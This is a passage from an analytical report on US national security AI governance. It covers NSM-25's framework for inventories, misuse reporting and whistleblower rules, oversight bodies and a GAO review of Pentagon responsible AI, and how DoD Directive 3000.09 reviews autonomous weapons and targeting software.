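An inventory can also omit whole programmes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in 2022 that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities. The same omission would have left the framework's inventory badly incomplete, because much of the AI it covered was classified. A reviewer with the right clearances could have checked for omissions by comparing the inventory with the agency's contracts and software licences.

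### Misuse, complaints and whistleblowers

The head of each agency had to designate officials to oversee privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety in the agency's use of AI. The framework gave a long list of tasks that "should be considered" for these officials, including keeping standard records, seeking comments from outside groups, documenting misuse and incidents, and ensuring that people could complain about the agency's AI, anonymously where appropriate. On a literal reading, an agency could have considered a complaints procedure, decided against it and still complied.

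Existing law filled part of that gap. Public Law 110-53, the 2007 statute that governs privacy and civil liberties officers, required the main security departments to have procedures for complaints about privacy and civil liberties. But a traveller can complain about an AI tool only if she knows that one was involved, and the framework gave her no right to be told. She would more likely have complained that officers kept stopping her at the airport, and someone inside the agency would have had to trace the problem to the tool.

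The list of tasks also included reporting misuse found through monitoring. The privacy and civil liberties officer would report it to the agency's leaders and the Chief AI Officer, to the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence where applicable, and to the National Security Adviser "as appropriate". The framework did not define misuse or set a deadline for reporting it, although it gave Chief AI Officers three days to report exceptions they had authorised.

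A separate, firmer rule on accountability required agencies' updated policies to include processes for reporting misuse, investigating the reports and taking corrective action. An inspector could have tested those processes by choosing one reported incident and asking what the investigator found and what changed as a result.

The framework also required agencies to update their whistleblower protections "as appropriate". Everyone who used AI in a national security system, or otherwise for military or intelligence purposes, had to be able to tell oversight officials if they thought it was improperly harming civil liberties, privacy or safety. Because this wording covered users, a contractor's engineer who had built a tool but never operated it would have been protected only under a broad reading or another law. The rule also created no new penalty for retaliation.

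Oversight officials were to consider working confidentially, so that staff could speak without fear of reprisal. But confidentiality did not extend to "significant misconduct", including violations of law, and the text does not specify whether this means misconduct by the whistleblower or misconduct the whistleblower reports. The first would be an ordinary exception. Under the second, an analyst who revealed an illegal use of AI could have had less protection than a colleague who reported a minor fault. The first reading makes more sense, but an analyst deciding whether to speak would have wanted to know in advance which one applied.

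### Data policies due by 21 July 2025

Department heads had 270 days to establish or update their policies on data. These policies had to cover, among other things, checking training data for bias and gaps, reviewing data quality after a tool is in use, protecting civil liberties when collecting and keeping data, and auditing AI.

The most unusual topic was how to handle a model whose training data has a problem. For example, an intelligence agency might train a model on intercepted messages, and a court might later rule that the agency collected some of them unlawfully. The agency can delete the messages, but the model still contains what it learned from them and may reproduce parts of them. The framework required a policy on documenting, managing and retaining such models. It did not require deleting or retraining them, so a department could have met the deadline with a policy that let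 it keep using them.

The same provision covered models that could be used for purposes other than the one for which an agency had collected the data. For example, a model trained on visa photographs might also help identify people at a protest. Rules on reusing data often apply to the files themselves, so an official could argue that they do not cover the model. A good policy would have closed that loophole by applying the original limits to the model too.

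### Who could see the records

Oversight officials also had to report on their AI work to the head of their agency at least once a year. They were to include the report's privacy and civil liberties material in existing reports, such as those sent to Congress under the 2007 statute. They had to keep the report unclassified as far as practicable and make it public as far as secrecy and the law allowed. It gave outsiders their best opportunity under the framework to learn how an agency supervised its AI, but the agency decided how much to release.

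| Record | Executive branch | Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of high-impact uses | National Security Adviser | No duty to send it | No duty to publish it |
| Reports of misuse | Agency leaders and Chief AI Officer, sometimes others | No duty to send them | No duty to publish them |
| Oversight officials' yearly report | Head of the agency | Privacy and civil liberties matters, through existing reports | As far as secrecy and law allowed |
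| Waivers | Agency leaders and National Security Adviser | Each waiver, with its justification | Yearly totals only |
| Bans and high-impact categories a department added | National Security Adviser | No separate duty | Yes, except classified annexes |
| Data policies | No recipient named | No duty to send them | No duty to publish them |

Congress could ask for any of these records, and its committees can demand documents, but a committee has to know what to ask for. It could have learned that from the inventory, which went only to the White House.

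### Whether the executive branch was checking itself

This table fits the ACLU's complaint that security agencies were left to police themselves. Officials who wanted to use AI sent the inventory to a National Security Adviser who was urging them to adopt AI faster. No outsider received the list, so none could point out the mistake if an agency left out a tool or understated its risks.

Defenders of the framework can reply that it added to older forms of oversight without replacing any. It directed officials with existing oversight roles to continue under their statutory powers. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate their own agencies and report to both Congress and the agency head, also kept their powers, as did congressional committees. A presidential memorandum could not have removed these powers, because they rest on statute or the Constitution.

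That reply is correct about legal powers, but an office needs people and some independence to use them.

Inspectors general had already begun to examine AI. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) reported on the CDAO, the office that leads the Pentagon's work on AI. It recommended that the CDAO publish a plan for working with the rest of the department, and decide which older guidance to drop or bring into its AI policy. The Pentagon produced a plan and said it was revising the guidance. This showed that an inspector general could get a response, although the review was not about the framework, which was then three weeks old.

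In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including those at the Departments of Defense and State. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. The auditors and investigators in their offices kept their legal powers. But an inspector general who expects to be dismissed after an unwelcome report has a reason to choose safer subjects, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that an audit had been avoided.

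Some civil liberties staff also lost their jobs. In March 2025 DHS announced deep cuts to its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigates complaints against the department. The framework required department heads to give oversight officials enough information, expertise, training and funding. A department that cut such an office while expanding its use of AI would have struggled to show that it had met this requirement.

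The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, and the 2007 statute requires the privacy officers to send it their reports. The framework gave the Board no new task. The Board could have examined a terrorist watchlist tool under its existing powers, but not most military AI.

President Trump fired two of the Board's members without cause, James (2026) writes in the Brennan Center's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. The dismissals in January 2025 left the Board without the three members it needs for a quorum. The case was before a federal appeals court in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the members' lawyer argued Congress showed it wanted an independent Board when it moved the Board out of the Executive Office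 of the President and deleted a crucial clause from its statute. A Supreme Court ruling earlier that year, known as *Slaughter*, probably made the case harder to win. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* reports that the ruling expanded the president's power to remove executive officials, with few exceptions.

The Board's staff have kept working, and in April 2026 they released a report on Section 702, the law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a legal blog that supports renewing the law, summarises its figures. FBI searches for information on Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and the bureau complied with the latest search rules 98.5% of the time. A comparable report on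 a watchlist tool would have shown how many people it flagged and how often officers rejected a flag, but the framework did not expressly require departments to publish either figure.

Congress offers the best support for the defenders' reply, because the president cannot dismiss its members or its auditors. Its oversight of military AI continued after January 2025, although much of it consisted of questions. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said the Pentagon often lacked clarity about "who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). On 21 September 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. As members of the minority party, they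 can't compel an answer to their letter. A GAO review can produce much more, but it takes time. A Senate report in 2024 called for a review of responsible AI at the Pentagon, and GAO published it in October 2026, four months after President Trump rescinded NSM-25.

### What agencies issued

By 21 July 2025, any covered agency should have been able to give an inspector the name of its Chief AI Officer, a list of its governance board's members, its guidance under NSM-25 and its new data policies. An agency could have relied on an existing officer and board, so a document from before October 2024 might count as evidence of either. The guidance and data policies had to take account of the new rules.

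Directive 139-08 is good evidence that DHS had a written policy by then, but not that its intelligence offices tested their tools or trained their operators as the framework required.

The Pentagon has made less information public. The CDAO's guidance on AI risk only refers project teams to the framework, and a team that ignored it would not have violated any departmental order.

Neither document contains evidence that an agency sent the National Security Adviser an inventory, reported a case of misuse or finished its data policies on time. Nor does either indicate whether the Director of National Intelligence or the Departments of Justice, Energy or State issued their own guidance. Compliance is therefore unproven, but the framework let agencies keep most of these records to themselves, so even a fully compliant agency could have left little public evidence.

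An AI compliance plan that Justice or Energy published under OMB's civilian memoranda would show nothing about compliance with the framework, even if it described human oversight in detail. Better evidence would be dated guidance that cites NSM-25 or the framework, names the responsible officials and explains how offices should record high-impact uses. The oversight officials' yearly reports would be better still, because they should describe work already done.

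### The GAO review of October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Department of Defense carried out its "Responsible AI" policy. The policy is based on six tenets that the Deputy Secretary of Defense set out in a May 2021 memorandum. They cover governance, trust in the systems, how the department buys and builds them, the requirements it writes for them, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. The department's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) turned the tenets into 64 tasks. Military Times reports that 29 of these were still incomplete in April 2026.

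GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* explains. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an article by NPR, gives the main answers:

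- Four of the 10 officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.
- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.

Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage.

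The first answer could mean two things. A project's requirements might conflict with a tenet, for instance by ruling out monitoring, or they might not mention the subject, leaving a gap that the team can still fill. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) words the answer differently, saying that the four officials reported no requirements that matched the tenets. This wording suggests that the officials meant gaps, but neither version excludes a conflict.

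The answer on monitoring is more worrying, because an official who is building a target recognition tool and doesn't know whether anyone will monitor it probably has no budget or staff set aside for the job. Monitoring is much easier to plan while engineers are still deciding what data the tool should record.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which was supposed to help these teams, had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the department had placed the CDAO, which used to report to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* records arguments for and against the move. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the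 Pentagon's earlier AI centre, said it signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters called it the next step in a uniform, "AI-first" push. The framework required the Chief AI Officer to be the agency head's senior adviser on AI but did not specify a reporting line, so the move did not in itself break the rules.

The department's Responsible AI Working Council also stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Both of the framework's main 2025 deadlines, for the minimum practices in April and the data policies in July, fell within that gap. The council had no duties under the framework, and the department could have met the deadlines without it. But officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

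GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out when NPR checked on 22 October, only eight days after publication.

None of this directly shows whether the Pentagon complied with the framework, because GAO measured the projects against different rules. Czyz described the tenets as a memo rather than a department instruction, whereas the framework's minimum practices were mandatory for high-impact uses. A project could have fallen short of a tenet without breaching the framework, or followed every tenet and still lacked the written risk assessment the framework required.

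The timing and the sample also limit the evidence. The framework required its practices before an agency used a tool, so a team still building one was not yet out of compliance. Some projects may not have been high-impact, and any autonomous weapons among them would have come under Directive 3000.09. GAO selected only 10 of the 378 AI uses the department reported, so its finding that four of the 10 were misaligned cannot be generalized to all of the Pentagon's AI. The answers also do not cover other departments.

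The review is still relevant to the framework because the framework encouraged agencies to draw on the Pentagon's 2022 pathway for good practice. In April 2026, when NSM-25 was still in force, the Pentagon had yet to complete almost half of the work in that pathway. A department with three people in its responsible AI division would have struggled to help hundreds of projects meet the framework's more detailed requirements.

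In a direct test, auditors would have chosen high-impact uses at random from the framework's inventory and asked for each one's risk assessment, test results, operator training records, accountable official and any waiver. They could then have watched the operators at work, since they could not have learned from even a complete file whether anyone was catching the tool's mistakes.

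## Approving autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and "successor or related policies", in a single sentence after its list of high-impact activities. The framework's minimum practices therefore did not govern weapons that choose their own targets.

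Such a weapon therefore had to meet a different test. The people who commanded and operated it had to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to approve the weapon, and an agency's Chief AI Officer had no vote. The directive dates from 2012 and does not depend on NSM-25, so it stayed in force when President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

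The framework's sentence left it unclear whether its nine bans still applied to weapons. They probably did, because the sentence comes after the bans, in the part on high-impact uses. The directive applies only to organisations within the Department of Defense, so an agency outside the department that wanted an armed autonomous drone would have had no obvious way to obtain the three approvals.

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force but excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. An unarmed surveillance drone was therefore subject to the framework until June 2026, but arming it would have brought it under the directive.

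### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target, and a simple weapon can be more autonomous than a sophisticated one.

An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and attack radar transmitters in the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition.

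An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but an operator can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches would be an example. The directive treats these weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so adding a stop button to an autonomous weapon doesn't remove it from the category.

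A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. A homing missile that nobody can recall still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that its sensor will detect only the chosen target.

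The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised ones with a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones with a human out of the loop. These labels are useful as long as "in the loop" means that a person selects the target, but not necessarily the moment of firing.

A specific target group must be a particular set of things, such as one formation of enemy tanks, not a type of thing, such as a model of tank. An operator selects the targets when she sends a drone against six tanks on her screen, but the drone selects them if she tells it to attack any tank of that model in a valley.

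The definitions also overlap, which matters for upgrades. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select targets, but semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only those an operator selects. A drone that can choose its own targets, but that the Army intends to use only with an operator's approval, meets both definitions. The review rules resolve the overlap by intention, exempting semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode "intended to function" autonomously.

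Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can carry out a whole mission themselves, but that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. If so, design choices and operating procedures keep the Altius semi-autonomous. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in ways that require senior approval without first getting that approval. But a unit under attack could change a software setting much faster than the Pentagon could complete a review.

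### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The requirement of appropriate human judgment applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. According to the Congressional Research Service, people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they can make those decisions before launch and do not have to control the weapon manually.

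For example, a commander who has studied an empty stretch of sea might release a weapon to attack any enemy warship it finds there in the next hour. Nobody approves the attack on each individual ship, but the commander has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, and has considered whether fishing boats might be present. In a busy port, the same order would leave far more to the weapon's software, and reviewers could reasonably decide that the level of human judgment was no longer appropriate.

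The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy, and the 2023 directive does not use it either. Yet a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how the military uses its current weapons, but the directive does not require it. Its procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets would be unnecessary if an operator always had to select the target.

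The US government defended the flexible wording in a 2018 white paper, arguing that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. That flexibility is sensible for a ship facing 20 missiles at once, but "appropriate" is as vague here as in the framework's clause on human oversight.

The directive is more specific than the framework in other respects. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the weapon's, show the weapon's status, and give trained operators a clear way to switch its functions on and off.

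### Two approvals by senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must approve it both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

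In most programmes, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, so engineers can experiment with an autonomous weapon before any of these officials has approved it. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use. A prototype still needs the second approval if troops are going to use it in combat.

The two reviews cover similar subjects, but the first relies largely on designs and plans, while the second requires more evidence of what the weapon and its operators can do.

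| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | The weapon, its controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
| Limits on engagements | The design keeps to the intended time and area, or the weapon stops or asks for input | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate item |
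| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogramme the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and in use, and the controls are easy to understand |
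| AI principles | There are plans to follow the department's principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The directive does not set a maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures for them, so an outsider could not use it to determine whether a weapon that misidentifies one vehicle in 100 should pass.

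A working group of officials from across the department supports the reviewers. It includes representatives of the department's general counsel, its testing office and the CDAO. The military services can ask the group whether a weapon needs review.

### Exemptions and waivers

The following weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks;
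- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

The supervised defensive weapons are exempt only if they select "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets can qualify, but one that selects approaching soldiers cannot, even if an operator is watching. An exempt weapon can still kill people, because an attacking aircraft counts as equipment and may have a crew.

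Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review. The directive also calls for the department's acquisition rules to require a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt. Responsible officials should make that record before development and again before fielding. This is better than the framework's treatment of low-impact uses, which did not expressly require any record. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for more clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review. The directive makes the services responsible for submitting weapons, so a service that wrongly considers its weapon exempt may never submit it for review.

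The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The Deputy Secretary cannot use this power to waive the directive's separate requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require the Deputy Secretary to give reasons in writing. The framework was stricter on the last two points, since a waiver lasted at most a year and needed a written determination.

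### When a drone gets software to choose its own targets

Suppose an Army attack drone marks possible targets on a screen but cannot strike one until an operator approves it. The drone is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, but the Army must still test it, train its operators and complete a legal review.

The enemy then starts jamming the radio link, and many drones lose contact before anyone can approve a target. The Army proposes a software update that will let an operator mark a square on a map, set a 40-minute time limit and tell the drone to attack armoured vehicles. If the link fails, the drone will choose which vehicle to attack.

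This makes the drone an autonomous weapon. "Armoured vehicles" is a class of target, so the operator has not selected a specific group. The exemptions for supervised defensive weapons do not apply, even if an operator can stop the drone while the link works, because the drone attacks rather than defending a base or a vehicle. It still counts as an autonomous weapon if it keeps the old mode alongside the new one, because the directive expressly includes weapons with both. The Army needs the first three approvals before formally developing the update and three more before giving it to troops.

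The reviewers should ask what the drone does when it reaches the edge of the square or its 40 minutes run out. The directive allows it to stop or request further input from an operator, but a jammed drone cannot reach the operator, so it has to break off the attack. The reviewers should also ask for tests with decoys, because an enemy who knows how the software recognises armour will try to fool it.

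How often the drone strikes the wrong target depends on its surroundings as well as its software. Suppose the square contains ten enemy armoured vehicles and 40 civilian lorries, and the software recognises all the armour but mistakes 2% of the lorries for it. On average, the software identifies ten real targets and 0.8 false ones. If the drone picks among them at random, about 7% of its strikes hit a lorry. Near a town with 400 lorries and the same number of armoured vehicles, the software identifies about eight false targets, and more than 40% of strikes hit a lorry. An approval based on tests in open country would be a poor guide to how the drone performs near the town.

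Directive 3000.09 requires new approvals if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. Moving a drone approved for open country to a town should meet that test. A small software correction probably would not, but developers may update an AI model many times, and the directive doesn't specify how many small changes add up to a substantial one.

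If the Army cannot wait, one of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. A good request would limit the waiver to the area with heavy jamming and to the time needed to complete the review, although the directive requires neither limit. If the Deputy Secretary granted the waiver on 1 March, the Secretary of Defense would have to notify Congress by 31 March.

### What Congress and the public learn

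Congress added that duty in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Each notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the department expects it to last. The notice must be unclassified, although the Secretary may add a classified annex. The duty also covers any successor to the directive.

The Congressional Research Service explains that two earlier defence acts require other reports. Under the fiscal 2024 act, the Secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act added legal reviews to that report. Members of the defence committees should therefore know which weapons the department has approved. As far as their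 published descriptions show, none of these provisions requires the department to tell the public.

The department disclosed a little more in March 2019, when a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, more than six years after the first directive. This could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or that the services had kept their projects within the exemptions. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. One defence expert told the outlet that the process had started but the details were "not unclassified".

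It is unknown how many weapons have been through the review, how many failed, or whether the reviewers have ever asked for changes. Just Security reads the directive as indicating that the military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The directive alone does not support that conclusion, because it allows such weapons with approval and does not list approvals. The article also notes that the department has not directly denied deploying them.

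The good reasons for hiding a weapon's range or its weaknesses against jamming do not apply to the number of reviews in a year or the number of weapons the reviewers rejected. Human Rights Watch argued that transparency would build trust and make the policy easier to monitor, and publishing those two figures would be a simple first step.

### The update due by 3 September 2026

NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. There appears to be no public report that the department issued the update by the 3 September deadline or in the three months that followed. It may have done so without announcing it, since the notice to Congress that the law requires need not be public. Until a new text appears, the public cannot tell whether any of the 2023 safeguards have changed.

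The White House memorandum gives only general instructions for the new version, which should promote the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and must be consistent with the memorandum's broader policy. That policy could support different revisions. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and some officials may see two rounds of senior approval as such a barrier. But it also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone that selects targets after losing its radio link is hard to reconcile with this definition.

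Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to the department on 12 June to ask about the risks of rewriting the policy so quickly. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, so that an ally would withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. This risk gives commanders a military reason to want careful testing. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, but had heard nothing when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

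Anyone comparing a new version with the 2023 text should first check whether it keeps the phrase about human judgment and both rounds of approval. They should then check the exemptions, because a revision could leave the review unchanged but exempt many offensive weapons from it.

### Clearer definitions or a binding rule

Some critics mainly want the update to clarify the definitions. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the drones search the area for each tank separately, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. A time limit on each selection, or a requirement to ask a person again once a group breaks up, would resolve most such cases.

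CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* focuses on software that directs many drones at once. It proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands the munitions. Otherwise, a service might treat each drone as semi-autonomous because it attacks only the target it receives, even though a program selected that target. The 2023 directive already rules out this reading because it defines an operator as a person and requires an operator to select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets. Stating this outright would still make it harder to overlook.

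Clearer definitions would not necessarily lead to stricter rules. CSIS wants the United States to field autonomous weapons sooner and argues that the country is falling behind Russia, but its evidence is inconsistent. It first writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia is closest, which weakens the case for hurrying. It later writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

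Other critics think the rule itself is too weak. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that, in experts' view, the revision refined the review process without forbidding any autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch objected that the revision did nothing to curb the spread of such weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement by statute. It argues from operational risk and considers the spread of modern AI into more kinds of military operations more urgent than autonomy itself.

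The best reason for a statute is that it would last. A Deputy Secretary of Defense signed the 2023 directive, and whoever holds that post can waive the review it requires. Only Congress could repeal a statute, and its members would have to vote in public.

However, a law that required approval for every target would prevent a ship's defences from reacting to a salvo of missiles in time, and make many drones useless once the enemy jammed their radios. A narrower law could require an operator to select the target only when it is a person or the strike is offensive. It could exempt supervised missile defence, much as the directive already does.

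Defenders of the directive reply that it already deals with the main dangers. Lawfare, a national security law publication, described the 2023 update as an important step in balancing the speed of adoption with safety. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the update at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense at the time that it was "not a major policy change". In 2026 he told NOTUS that the department had written the text to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. In the same article, Republican Senator Mike Rounds warned that a new policy might be out of date within six months.

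Trusting the military's self-interest is reasonable when a failure would hurt its own troops, but less reassuring when the people at risk are civilians far from any American soldier. Horowitz himself told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" by enshrining in law the central role of people in decisions to use force, and he did not argue that the directive was enough.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

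The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, which it finished on 10 June 2026, would write the directive's review process into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds design requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if the weapon fails. The weapon must also record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to maintain a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, a requirement that is not in the 2023 directive.

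NOTUS objects that the draft does not explain what human judgment would look like. The objection is largely right, because the draft lists what an operator must be able to do but not when she must do it. The law's effect on the jammed drone would depend mainly on whether a weapon "allows for" supervision if the operator can supervise it only while the radio works. If it does, the law would change little for that drone; otherwise, the Army could not use the new mode as intended.

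The draft would also rely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to Liang. Good testing requirements will achieve little if the office has too few people to run the tests.

The House Armed Services Committee's shorter version requires the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more decisions to the department. Other senators introduced their own bills, including Adam Schiff's *S. 4697* (2026) on design and safety requirements for these weapons. The final act was still unsettled in October 2026, when the National Law Review wrote that it remained to be seen whether Congress would adopt another provision of the Senate committee's bill, which would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems.

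The Pentagon is already planning such a command. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command is meant to unite the military's scattered drone programmes and field new systems faster. CSIS puts the fiscal 2027 budget request for the department's existing autonomous warfare group at roughly $54 billion, up from a budget of $225 million when the group began in late 2025.

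If even a small share of that money buys weapons that select their own targets, the same few officials will have many more weapons to review, and the services will have a stronger incentive to classify a weapon as semi-autonomous or ask for a waiver.

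## Using AI to choose targets and estimate civilian casualties

A weapon that selects its own targets needs senior approval under Directive 3000.09, but software that recommends targets to an officer may not need it, because the software does not fire anything. For example, a program in a headquarters might compare satellite images with intelligence reports and list 200 buildings to bomb. If officers approved the list and pilots dropped the bombs, the program would have influenced every strike even though no weapon selected a target.

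The directive sets its standard of human judgment for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, as The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes. It covers some AI that gives advice, such as a drone function that marks possible targets on the operator's screen, because that function is part of the weapon. A planning tool that serves many units and many kinds of weapon is much harder to describe as part of a weapon. The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would address this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would require Pentagon guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force.

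### The ban on untested casualty estimates

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* applied to advice from AI. It required the government to obey the law, including the law of war, whenever it used force "informed by AI systems". It also barred agencies from using AI to estimate casualties and other collateral damage before "kinetic action" (an attack with physical force) unless they met two conditions.

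The ban expressly included "identifying the presence of noncombatants", so it covered a program that only labelled a courtyard as empty as well as one that predicted the number of deaths. It did not cover estimates made after a strike, and it probably did not cover a cyberattack that cut off a hospital's power, even if the attack endangered many patients.

The first condition was "rigorous testing and assurance" within the system's "well-defined uses" and across its entire lifecycle. For example, if engineers had tested an image model only on farmland in daylight, those tests would not have justified using it to count people in a city at night. Testing also had to continue after an agency updated the model. But the framework set no maximum error rate, so one command could have accepted a tool that missed one person in 20 while another rejected it.

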